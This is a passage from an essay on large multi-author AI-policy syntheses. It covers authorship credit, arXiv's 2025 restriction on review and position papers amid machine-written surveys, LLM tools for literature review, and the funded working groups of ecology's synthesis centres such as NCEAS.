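AI research may also have changed too much for the older studies to be a reliable guide. The tenure and grant data end in 2014 and the citation data in 2016, before large language models made AI policy a career. A company or a government institute may now hire an assistant professor of computer science because she coordinated a synthesis. That would weaken the penalty for her, but not for a historian or a lawyer with fewer employers to choose from.

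### Dividing the credit more fairly

Authors can reduce the guesswork about who did what without waiting for universities to change. A contribution statement lists each coauthor's work, which helps a committee judge them individually, although the coauthors write it themselves and nobody checks it. It is most useful when it includes jobs that readers can't detect from the text, such as chasing late sections or editing the whole paper four times. CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles that many journals use, covers some of this work under "project administration".

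Sarsons and colleagues' own paper is a good example of how to credit coauthors clearly. Heather Sarsons had a paper close to publication when three other researchers told the journal that her experiment overlapped with one they had discussed with her and later run themselves. The four agreed to merge the projects. They listed Sarsons first and the others alphabetically, and explained in a first-page note who had designed and run which experiment, so a committee judging any of them has much less to guess about who did what.

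Chris Olah advises agreeing on who contributed what before deciding author order, which also produces the record that a committee would want. Brundage adds that leaders should openly tell the whole group if the order seems unfair or if nobody can tell what would be fair. This doesn't make the order fair, but a contributor who learns about the problem early can renegotiate or leave.

Brundage also wants to bar nominal authors, who contributed nothing material, because listing them demoralises everyone who did serious work. His minimum for authorship is substantive feedback on the text, which still leaves a wide gap between the least active author and the person who ran the project for a year. Dividing authors into tiers, as the credentials paper and *Foundational Challenges* do, deals with that gap better than a minimum can.

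The consultative management that Brundage borrows from Bozeman and Youtie can prevent some disputes over credit. For authorship, this means asking contributors at the start what they expect, and asking again when someone takes over a section or drops out. A junior author who has done twice her share then has a chance to say so before the names are final. But consultation takes time, most of it from the same overworked coordinator.

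All these rules help divide the credit a synthesis earns, but they don't increase the total. If Maya's department counts the synthesis as one publication, even a perfect contribution statement can give her credit for at most one in a year when she might have published two. To change that, committees would have to judge a synthesis by how useful it is to other people, or someone would have to pay for the coordinator's time, as ecology funders have done.

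## arXiv's 2025 rule on reviews and the spread of machine-written surveys

Universities may give researchers little credit for a large synthesis, but until recently researchers could at least reach readers quickly by posting one on arXiv. arXiv is a free online archive for papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields, usually posted before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is scholarly and in the right subject but don't peer-review it. Cornell University hosted arXiv for 25 years, until the archive became an independent nonprofit in July 2026. It holds nearly 3 million papers and gets tens of millions of downloads a month, according to Physics Today.

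Every paper in the hand count of syntheses is on arXiv. arXiv suits them because it has no page limit, charges nothing and lets authors post revised versions. It also puts reports from governments and nonprofits in front of AI researchers who don't visit those organisations' websites. In AI, a paper on arXiv can be a "status-conferring accomplishment", as the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson put it in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

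### The rule and the reasons for it

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section restricted submissions of review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Under the practice it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), a journal or conference must first accept such a paper after peer review. Authors must send proof of acceptance, and moderators will probably reject a paper without it.

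arXiv's main reason was volume. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and 404 Media quoted its complaint that most were "little more than annotated bibliographies", with no real discussion of open questions. Language models had made them easy to produce. The moderators are volunteers and had no time to sort the good ones from the bad, so arXiv decided to rely on journals and conferences to do it.

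arXiv also said that this wasn't really a new rule, because reviews and position papers had never been among the types of paper it officially accepted. Moderators had let some in at their discretion, usually when the author was well known and the subject was of scholarly interest. Its written policy mostly bears this out. *Policies for specific content types* names neither kind of paper among those arXiv typically accepts or among those it typically refuses, though it does refuse "opinion pieces" and "proposals for future research". A strict moderator could apply the second label to a list of 214 research questions. But the same policy welcomes books that contain "current reviews" of interest to professionals.

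In practice, the rule was new for authors, because moderators might have accepted a good survey in September 2025 but rejected the same one in November.

### Were reviews the problem?

arXiv published no figures to show that reviews were worse than other papers. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tried to supply them. They used a language model to sort computer-science papers into two groups by title and abstract, with position papers counted as reviews. Then they estimated how much of each group a machine had written. One of their two methods, called Alpha, looks at how often certain adjectives occur across a whole group of papers. The other is Pangram, a commercial detector that judges one text at a time.

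| Computer-science papers on arXiv | Reviews and position papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written in 2023 (Pangram) | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Machine-written in 2025 (Pangram) | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Machine-written in 2025 (Alpha) | 28.2% | 18.9% |
| All papers in 2025 | About 12,000 | About 141,000 |
| Machine-written papers in 2025 | 4,783 | 26,801 |

arXiv was therefore right that machines write a larger share of reviews, but there are so many more papers of other kinds that these contain between five and six times as many machine-written ones. Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule "makes little sense" as a way to save moderators' time. Their counts are rough, since the Pangram percentages applied to their own totals would give about 5,200 and 33,000, but the ratio hardly changes.

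Even if arXiv's rule had kept out every review, it would have excluded only about 8% of the computer-science papers posted in 2025. It would have excluded roughly three human-written reviews for every two machine-written ones.

This criticism is good but incomplete, because Elazar and Antoniak could study only papers that arXiv had posted. They asked for data on rejected submissions but didn't get it. If moderators were already rejecting many bad reviews, the posted papers would understate how much of the moderators' time reviews took up. The label "machine-written" is also too broad. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only about half of the reviews. Many authors had presumably written the paper themselves and asked a chatbot for the abstract.

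The more serious objection is that the rule affects some fields much more than others. They estimate that 49% of papers in Computers and Society, the arXiv computer-science category where much AI policy research appears, are reviews or position papers, compared with 2.4% in computer vision. "Safety research" had the highest share of any topic, at almost 60%, although an automatic system assigned the topics and this one isn't limited to AI safety. In these subjects, combining and arguing about existing work is a normal way to do research, and one paper may include a review, an argument and some new data.

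Researchers can still post a good survey on arXiv once a journal has accepted it, so Elazar and Antoniak go too far when they say arXiv could "censor" half of Computers and Society. For many surveys the rule means a delay, but delays matter in AI. *Foundational Challenges* appeared in its journal five months after the preprint, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* nine months after. If moderators had applied the new rule to those papers, readers would have had to find them elsewhere in the meantime.

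### More rules in 2026

Monthly submissions to arXiv continued to rise, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault (2026). The Russian news site The Insider reports that arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold over those two years. arXiv added three more restrictions during 2026.

In January, arXiv began requiring every new author to get an endorsement from an established one. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. The new requirement is no obstacle for a large synthesis, which almost always has coauthors who have posted there before.

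In October, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. It calls the limits temporary. A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. If it counted against every author, one coauthor who had reached the limit could hold up a paper by 48 people.

The restriction arXiv announced in May is much more dangerous for them. arXiv now suspends authors for a year if their paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked a language model's output, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. After the suspension, they may have to get new work through peer review before arXiv will accept it. One study that Richardson cites found nearly 150,000 such references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025.

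arXiv's code of conduct makes each author responsible for everything in the paper. Large syntheses work on the opposite principle. Brundage and colleagues, for example, state on the title page of the auditing paper that the listed authors contributed writing, research or review for "one or more sections". Suppose each of 48 authors has a 1% chance of leaving an invented reference in the draft. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38%. A careful editor would catch most of these, but somebody has to check every reference, and that is one more job for the core group.

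ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* argues that suspending dozens of people for one person's mistake is harsh, since each of them trusts the others to know their own specialty. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that it would not suspend all the members of a collaboration of thousands, and would leave it to the collaboration to find and punish whoever was responsible. That works for particle physicists, who have a standing organisation with its own rules for approving papers. A group of 48 people who came together for one paper has no such organisation, and arXiv hasn't said which teams it would treat this way.

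### How two syntheses still got in

The auditing paper appeared on arXiv in January 2026 and the second International AI Safety Report in February, both after the rule took effect. Neither had been through a journal or conference. Moderators treat submissions as confidential and don't publish their reasons, so outsiders can only guess why they accepted these two.

arXiv may have classed the auditing paper as research. The Decoder reported that the rule doesn't affect ordinary research papers, including those on technology's effects on society, and a new scheme of assurance levels is arguably a research result. A contact at arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that software first screens papers by title and abstract alone, then passes doubtful ones to a person. The auditing paper's title describes a step towards rigorous assessment and doesn't contain the word "survey" or "review". *Open Problems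 in Technical AI Governance* might have more trouble passing this screening.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is harder to see as anything but a review, since its writers set out to assess existing evidence. Moderators could have accepted it under the policy on books, counted its two rounds of expert comment as peer review, or used the same discretion as before. Its contributors include some of the best-known names in the field, so a moderator was unlikely to mistake it for the product of a paper mill. The citation lists Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who helps run arXiv, as a contributor, but nothing suggests that he took part in the decision.

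If discretion explains both cases, the rule does little harm to famous authors. It would mainly affect lesser-known groups, such as the doctoral students who led the two lists of open problems in 2024.

### Who can review a paper on ten subjects?

Brundage sees little use in formal peer review for megapapers, but he warns that authors who give up on scrutiny are on "the road to slop". He would have informal reviewers each thoroughly check a particular section, or a particular aspect of the whole paper.

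He is right that this covers more of the paper. Suppose a paper draws on ten disciplines and a journal finds three reviewers who each know two of them well. Specialists check at most six of the ten, and the other four get a general reader's opinion. Ten informal reviewers with a section each could cover all ten, and each would have less to read.

But authors don't control formal review, and adding more reviewers can't replace that advantage. An editor chooses the reviewers and can reject the paper. In Brundage's version, the authors choose the reviewers, probably from people they know, and decide which comments to accept. Readers see names in the acknowledgements but can't tell whether any of those people thought a section was wrong. A funder or an official with no other way to judge the paper would reasonably put more trust in a journal's decision, even one based on three overworked reviewers.

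Section-by-section review can also miss inconsistencies between sections. A security specialist and an economist might each approve their part of a paper on AI audits without noticing that the two parts use "independent" in different senses. Brundage's reviewers of "aspects" would help, as would an editor who reads the whole text.

The two approaches can be combined. An editor with no stake in a paper could assign each section to a specialist, ask one more person to review the argument as a whole, and publish all the reports. The safety report's two-stage review already does part of this, though its writers manage the process themselves. For a paper with ten sections, the editor would need about eleven reviewers instead of the usual three. Finding them would be hard, particularly now that journals are also flooded with submissions. ScienceAlert describes a study at one journal, *Organization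 Science*, that found submissions had risen steeply and fallen in quality since ChatGPT's release.

arXiv's rule adds to the pressure on journals, because it moves work from one group of unpaid volunteers to another. It also changes the practical side of Brundage's advice. Formal review may be a poor way to improve a megapaper, but for a group whose paper looks like a survey, it is now the price of a place on arXiv.

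### Other places to publish

Some journals still accept long surveys. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published both of the 2024 lists, and *ACM Computing Surveys* publishes little besides surveys. Two of the main AI conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, now run tracks for position papers. These tracks limit the main text to about eight or nine pages, so a group with a hundred pages would have to submit a summary of its argument and put the full version elsewhere.

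Universities and institutes can also host papers. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford authors to deposit the reviews and position papers that arXiv no longer takes, and gives each one a DOI, a permanent identifier that other authors can cite. When a synthesis has authors at 25 institutions, at least one of those institutions will usually have such a repository. Depositing a paper there keeps it available but does little to bring it readers, because few AI researchers look through university repositories for new papers.

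SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences that would seem to suit work on AI policy, had the same trouble as arXiv. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that it turned away papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI for around three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators. It still considered empirical studies of AI in society case by case. During those months, both archives could have rejected an unreviewed survey of AI risks.

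Newcomers publishing their first synthesis depend on arXiv far more than well-known or government-sponsored authors, who can manage without any archive. The safety report, for example, has its own website and launch events, and most of its readers in government probably never saw the arXiv version.

### What machines can already summarise

If language models can write thousands of reviews a year, it may be unnecessary for forty experts to write one together. That depends partly on the quality of the models' reviews, and two tests suggest that carefully built systems can write very good ones.

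The more impressive result comes from medicine. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Christian Cao and colleagues, compared a system called otto-SR with pairs of human reviewers on two of the main tasks in a systematic review. These reviews answer a narrow question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, by finding every study that meets fixed criteria and combining the results. In choosing studies, otto-SR kept 96.7% of those that belonged in the review, while the humans kept 81.7%, and both excluded about 98% of the rest. In copying data out of the studies, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the humans 79.7%.

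They then had it redo twelve reviews from Cochrane, the leading publisher of such work, in two days. They estimated that the same work would have taken people about twelve working years. For a typical review, it found two eligible studies that the original authors had probably missed. In three of the twelve, the updated analysis changed whether a result was statistically significant.

The team was testing its own product, and an error rate of about one item in fourteen is still high for results that doctors rely on. The task also suits a machine unusually well, because clinical trials follow a standard format and the criteria for including them are explicit. Someone writing about AI audits has no checklist for deciding whether a lawsuit, a company's blog post and an accident report from 1986 are all relevant.

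OpenScholar, by Akari Asai and colleagues, is closer to what a newcomer to AI safety would want. It answers research questions by searching 45 million open-access papers and writing a few paragraphs with references. Experts in several sciences compared its answers with ones that other experts had written. They preferred answers from the version built on OpenAI's GPT-4o 70% of the time, mainly because those answers covered more material. GPT-4o by itself did much worse and made up more than three-quarters of its references, so most of the improvement came from having the model search the papers.

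Both systems used models now more than a year old, so a current one would probably do better. The argument for forty human authors is already weak for the part of a synthesis that summarises published research. A machine could also update the summaries in *Foundational Challenges* every month, though an expert would still have to check them for invented references.

### What forty people still add

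OpenScholar can find only published work, so it misses the kind of unpublished experience that testers brought to the auditing paper. Better summarising will not recover that knowledge until someone writes it down. An AI system could interview the people who have it, but they would have to trust whoever ran the system with information that may be confidential under their contracts.

Machines also lack the reputations that human authors bring to a survey. Brundage argues that the "heft" of many authors from different backgrounds is hard to reproduce with a link to a chatbot's answer. This seems right, and that heft may matter more as surveys become easier to produce. At about 12,000 reviews and position papers a year in computer science, a newcomer would face more than thirty a day, and the names on the title page are one of the few quick ways to choose between them. But the names help only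 if those people did the work, which a reader can't tell from fluent text.

He thinks authors should use AI to attempt more ambitious papers, for instance by learning about more disciplines, while people remain the "system integrators" who judge how the pieces fit. AI can also save authors time on copy-editing and finding things to read.

This is a problem for his argument about costly signals, which depends on the time authors give up. If AI cuts each author's share from two weeks to two days, more people will sign papers on subjects they care little about, and outsiders should be less impressed by their signatures. The signal stays strong only if authors spend the saved time on the same paper, for example by checking one another's sections, and tell readers they did.

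## Ecology's synthesis centres, where funders paid for the work

Most authors of a large AI synthesis aren't paid for the time they spend writing it, even with AI to help. Ecologists have had funded centres for this work since 1995, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, paid the University of California, Santa Barbara to open the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS). *Do synthesis centers synthesize?* (Hackett, Leahey and colleagues, 2021) counted nearly two dozen centres based on the same model by 2017. Their history is the best available evidence on what happens when somebody pays for synthesis.

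### How a working group starts

By the early 1990s ecologists had collected a great deal of data, but it was scattered across many places and formats. Someone who found a pattern in the fish on one reef couldn't easily check whether it held on others. In October 1992, 45 ecologists met to discuss a national centre for combining such data, and a committee then sent a proposal to NSF, according to the LTER Network, a group of long-term ecological research sites. NSF held a competition, received seven full proposals and chose Santa Barbara's. According to *Call For Proposals* (1995) in LTER Network News, NSF gave the centre an estimated $10 million for its first five years to analyse existing data, without collecting any of its own.

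The centre has no permanent faculty. Most of its research happens in working groups, which meet for several days at a time over two or three years. A scientist who wants to lead one writes a proposal that sets out a question, names the members and shows that the data exist and their owners will share them. NCEAS's *Working Group Proposal Planning Guidance* (2024) recommends inviting 12 to 16 people to each meeting, from a mix of disciplines, sectors and career stages, including some who have never worked together.

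A board of outside scientists reviews the proposals. According to NCEAS's *1998 National Science Foundation Site Visit* (1998), the centre supported 52 of the 149 proposals that researchers sent in unprompted during its first three years, or 35%. Board members and staff had asked for another 36 projects, about 40% of all those the centre supported, so knowing a board or staff member probably improved a researcher's chances.

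### What the centre pays for

NCEAS pays for travel, hotels and meals. It also provides meeting rooms, computing, help with data and, if the leader wants one, a facilitator. In a call for groups studying the Gulf of Mexico, NCEAS (2023) offered $75,000 to $125,000 per group but would not pay the leaders' salaries. A later call also ruled out salaries for the other members.

The participants, or the employers who pay them, therefore donate the time. If 14 people attend three five-day meetings, they give 210 working days, nearly a year's work for one person. At an assumed $500 a day, that time is worth $105,000, about as much as the grant, not counting the work they do between meetings.

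Much of that remaining work falls on a few people. *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes* (Specht and Crowston, 2022) reports comments from members of 22 groups at NCEAS-style centres and a similar project. One said that "many folks in the group did little or nothing". Another regretted not having done more after the meetings and blamed an intense period in their "real" job.

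A grant like this would give Maya, the imaginary coordinator who gave up two ordinary papers to lead a synthesis, a travel budget and people to help her, but no more time. NCEAS does more for researchers who stay longer. In the 1990s it paid up to half the salary of sabbatical fellows (academics on leave from their universities). It also employed 10 to 12 postdoctoral researchers a year, most of whom joined at least one working group.

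Working groups also offer more first authorships than a megapaper does. The 22 groups had published 157 articles, or about seven each, so seven members of a typical group could each be first author of one. A megapaper with forty authors usually has one or two first authors. NCEAS advises group leaders that scientists without tenure generally care most about leading a paper.

The centre's projects were fairly cheap. As of 1998, it received about $2.75 million a year from NSF, California and the university. Three years of that funding, divided among the 88 projects it had supported, is about $94,000 each, or roughly twice that in today's money. This figure includes the cost of fellows and staff, but not the meetings that many of the groups had yet to hold.

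### A group on marine reserves

In the late 1990s the marine ecologist Jane Lubchenco proposed a working group on marine reserves, areas of sea that governments protect from fishing and other damage. Governments were creating more reserves, but the designs often relied on theory about land ecosystems, or on no theory at all, according to her summary in NCEAS's *1995-2001 Report to the National Science Foundation* (2001). Theory about land ecosystems can mislead at sea because the young of many marine animals drift long distances on currents, so a reserve may depend on breeding grounds far outside it.

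Ben Halpern, then a graduate student, reviewed 89 studies of individual reserves that nobody had yet combined. On average, organisms were about twice as dense in reserves as in unprotected waters, and their biomass (total weight) was nearly three times as high. *Ecological Applications* published his review in 2003, in a special issue that grew out of the group. Halpern now runs NCEAS and says that joining it as a student "profoundly changed the trajectory" of his career (*One of Santa Barbara's Best Kept Scientific Secrets Turns 30*, Santa Barbara Independent, 2025).

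In February 2001, before the journal published the papers, more than 150 marine scientists signed a consensus statement, issued by NCEAS, in favour of reserves. California was then planning reserves around the Channel Islands, off Santa Barbara, and Hackett and colleagues credit NCEAS groups with helping to develop them. A scientific panel advised the planners to protect 30 to 50% of the area. The reserves that took effect in 2003 covered much less, after strong objections from people who fished there.

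This is a clearer route from synthesis to policy than anyone has shown for the AI papers. It was also unusually easy, because nearby officials had already begun asking the question the group was trying to answer.

Many of the studies Halpern reviewed compared a reserve with the waters outside it. If officials had put reserves where fish were already plentiful, the reserves would look more effective than they were. Evaluations of synthesis centres have the same weakness, because the centres choose promising groups.

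### Did the funded groups do better?

Stephanie Hampton, then NCEAS's deputy director, and the sociologist John Parker published an early evaluation in *BioScience* in 2011. They compared the centre's working groups and found that those with more in-person meetings published more papers. Groups that included a scientist living at the centre did better still. Groups with members from many institutions also published more, whereas earlier research had found that spreading a project across institutions usually reduced its output. However, groups that are going well have more reason to meet again, so some of the extra meetings could be a result of success.

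Specht and Crowston examined how diverse membership affected the 22 groups, which had 389 members in total. Groups with a wider range of disciplines cited work from more fields and published in more fields, and groups that did both published more papers. A typical paper got the most citations when its group's range was moderate. Members of groups that drew on the most varied literature were less satisfied and thought their groups were less effective.

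Part of the link between breadth and output may be simple arithmetic. Specht and Crowston measured breadth with the Shannon index,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of a group's work in field *i*. A group with one paper in biology and one in environmental science scores ln 2, or 0.693. That is the most that two papers in one field each can score, yet it was the lowest score of any group. The highest, 1.874, belonged to a group with 18 papers. Groups that publish more have more chances to appear in different fields, so high output could be causing the breadth. The result for cited literature is less vulnerable to this problem, because even a single paper can cite dozens of journals.

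The sample also favours groups that went well, because Specht and Crowston left out groups where fewer than 20% of members answered the survey, and this tended to exclude groups that had published nothing. Averages can also hide many groups that published little. At NIMBioS, a centre for mathematical biology, more than 50 groups produced over 300 papers in a decade, but about half of the groups wrote the vast majority, according to an abstract from the Ecological Society of America (2020).

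Hackett and colleagues made a much larger comparison, between 1,526 papers from two centres (NCEAS and NESCent, which covered evolutionary biology) and about 397,000 others, mostly from leading journals in related fields. By 2013 the centres' papers had received about twice as many citations on average, and 12.7% of them were among the most-cited 5%, compared with 5.9% of the others. After adjusting for the journal, year and main topic of each paper, and for its numbers of authors, institutions and references, the researchers still found an advantage of about 67%. (Their coefficient of 0.51 is on a logarithmic scale, and e^0.51 is about 1.67.)

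The researchers also used software to identify the topics in each paper's title, abstract and keywords. The centres' papers covered slightly more topics than other papers, 6.8 compared with 6.2, but those topics were more closely related. Papers that covered more topics were cited less after the researchers adjusted for other differences, and papers with more authors covered fewer topics. The centres' papers were evidently popular for some reason other than the number of topics they covered. This is a problem for Brundage's expectation that a larger group will connect more fields and that readers will value the connection.

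The citation advantage doesn't prove that the centres improved anyone's work. The board turned down about two-thirds of unsolicited proposals, and the scientists it chose might have written well-cited papers anyway. A better test would compare groups that narrowly won funding with groups that narrowly missed it. NCEAS had rejected 97 proposals by 1998, but none of these three studies followed up the rejected applicants. People close to the centres also did much of the evaluation. Hampton and Parker are among Hackett's coauthors, and Specht had coordinated working groups.

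In a newer study, *Membership in team science institute enhances diversity of researchers' collaboration networks*, Barley, Dinh and colleagues (2025) report that joining an institute for team science gave researchers more diverse collaborators. If that also holds for working groups, they may create lasting connections between fields, which nobody has yet shown for the AI syntheses. Selection is a concern here too, because people who join such an institute are probably keener than most to work with strangers.

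### When the core grant ended

NSF limits how long it supports centres, and its core grant to NCEAS ended after 17 years, according to NCEAS's *Our History*. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation provided new money in 2013. UC Santa Barbara's *New Era for NCEAS* describes how the centre used it to bring charities, policymakers and resource managers directly into its projects. NSF later funded NCEAS again when it chose the centre to run the LTER Network's communications office, which also supports synthesis groups.

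NCEAS survived, but it is less free than it was to fund any good question an ecologist brings. Its *Calls for Proposals* are now usually tied to a particular programme, such as the Gulf initiative it runs with the US government's ocean agency. The centre's scientists also have to raise money, and Halpern recalls raising his own salary before he became director.

Many similar centres closed when their NSF money ran out. NESCent, for example, lasted from 2004 to 2015. NSF has continued to pay for synthesis, but often by opening new centres, such as ESIIL, which combines biology with computer science. In December 2023, Brazil launched a network to synthesise research on Amazonian biodiversity, with money for an initial five years, according to *Collaborative research networks as a strategy to synthesize knowledge of Amazonian biodiversity*.

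A time limit lets a funder try new ideas, but it breaks up a staff that has spent years learning how to run these groups. That loss could be worse for synthesis than for laboratory research, because a centre's main asset is its experience of getting strangers to work together.

### How far the lesson carries to AI policy

Ecologists were mainly pooling datasets. The LTER Network warns group leaders that cleaning data and making them compatible is the most time-consuming part of a synthesis, and a centre can hire programmers to help. AI policy authors more often pool judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* depended on judgements that programmers could not have made, such as how independent an auditor should be. An ecologist who doubts Halpern's averages can recalculate them from the 89 studies, but someone who doubts the paper's four levels of audit has to weigh the argument and decide how far to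 trust the authors' experience. An AI policy centre would therefore need fewer data staff and more facilitators and editors.

Commercial secrecy is another difference. NCEAS requires its groups to publish their data and code, whereas contracts keep much of what AI testers know confidential. A centre could offer them a neutral place to talk under the Chatham House Rule, as the organisers of the 2017 Oxford workshop did, but outsiders could not then check what they said.

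AI also changes much faster than ecosystems usually do. At the rates the UN panel gave, the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete would double five to nine times during a three-year working group. A centre for AI policy would have to finish most projects within months, probably by paying people to work on them full time for a few weeks. That would cost more per group than NCEAS's travel grants, but people would have to do much less of the work in their evenings.

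The ecological evidence also comes from smaller collaborations. The centres' papers averaged about five authors in Hackett's sample and nearly nine in Specht and Crowston's. The evidence supports paying a dozen people to meet repeatedly and write several papers, but it is little help in judging whether a funder should pay for one paper by forty people.

Some organisations already support large AI syntheses. Britain pays for staff to coordinate the International AI Safety Report. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, whose lead author worked there. In both cases the sponsor chose the subject. Under NCEAS's original model, any researcher could propose a subject to a standing board. An AI funder that copied this model could also run the test missing from ecology. It could draw lots among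 the proposals its reviewers rated about equally good, then track both those it funded and those it didn't.
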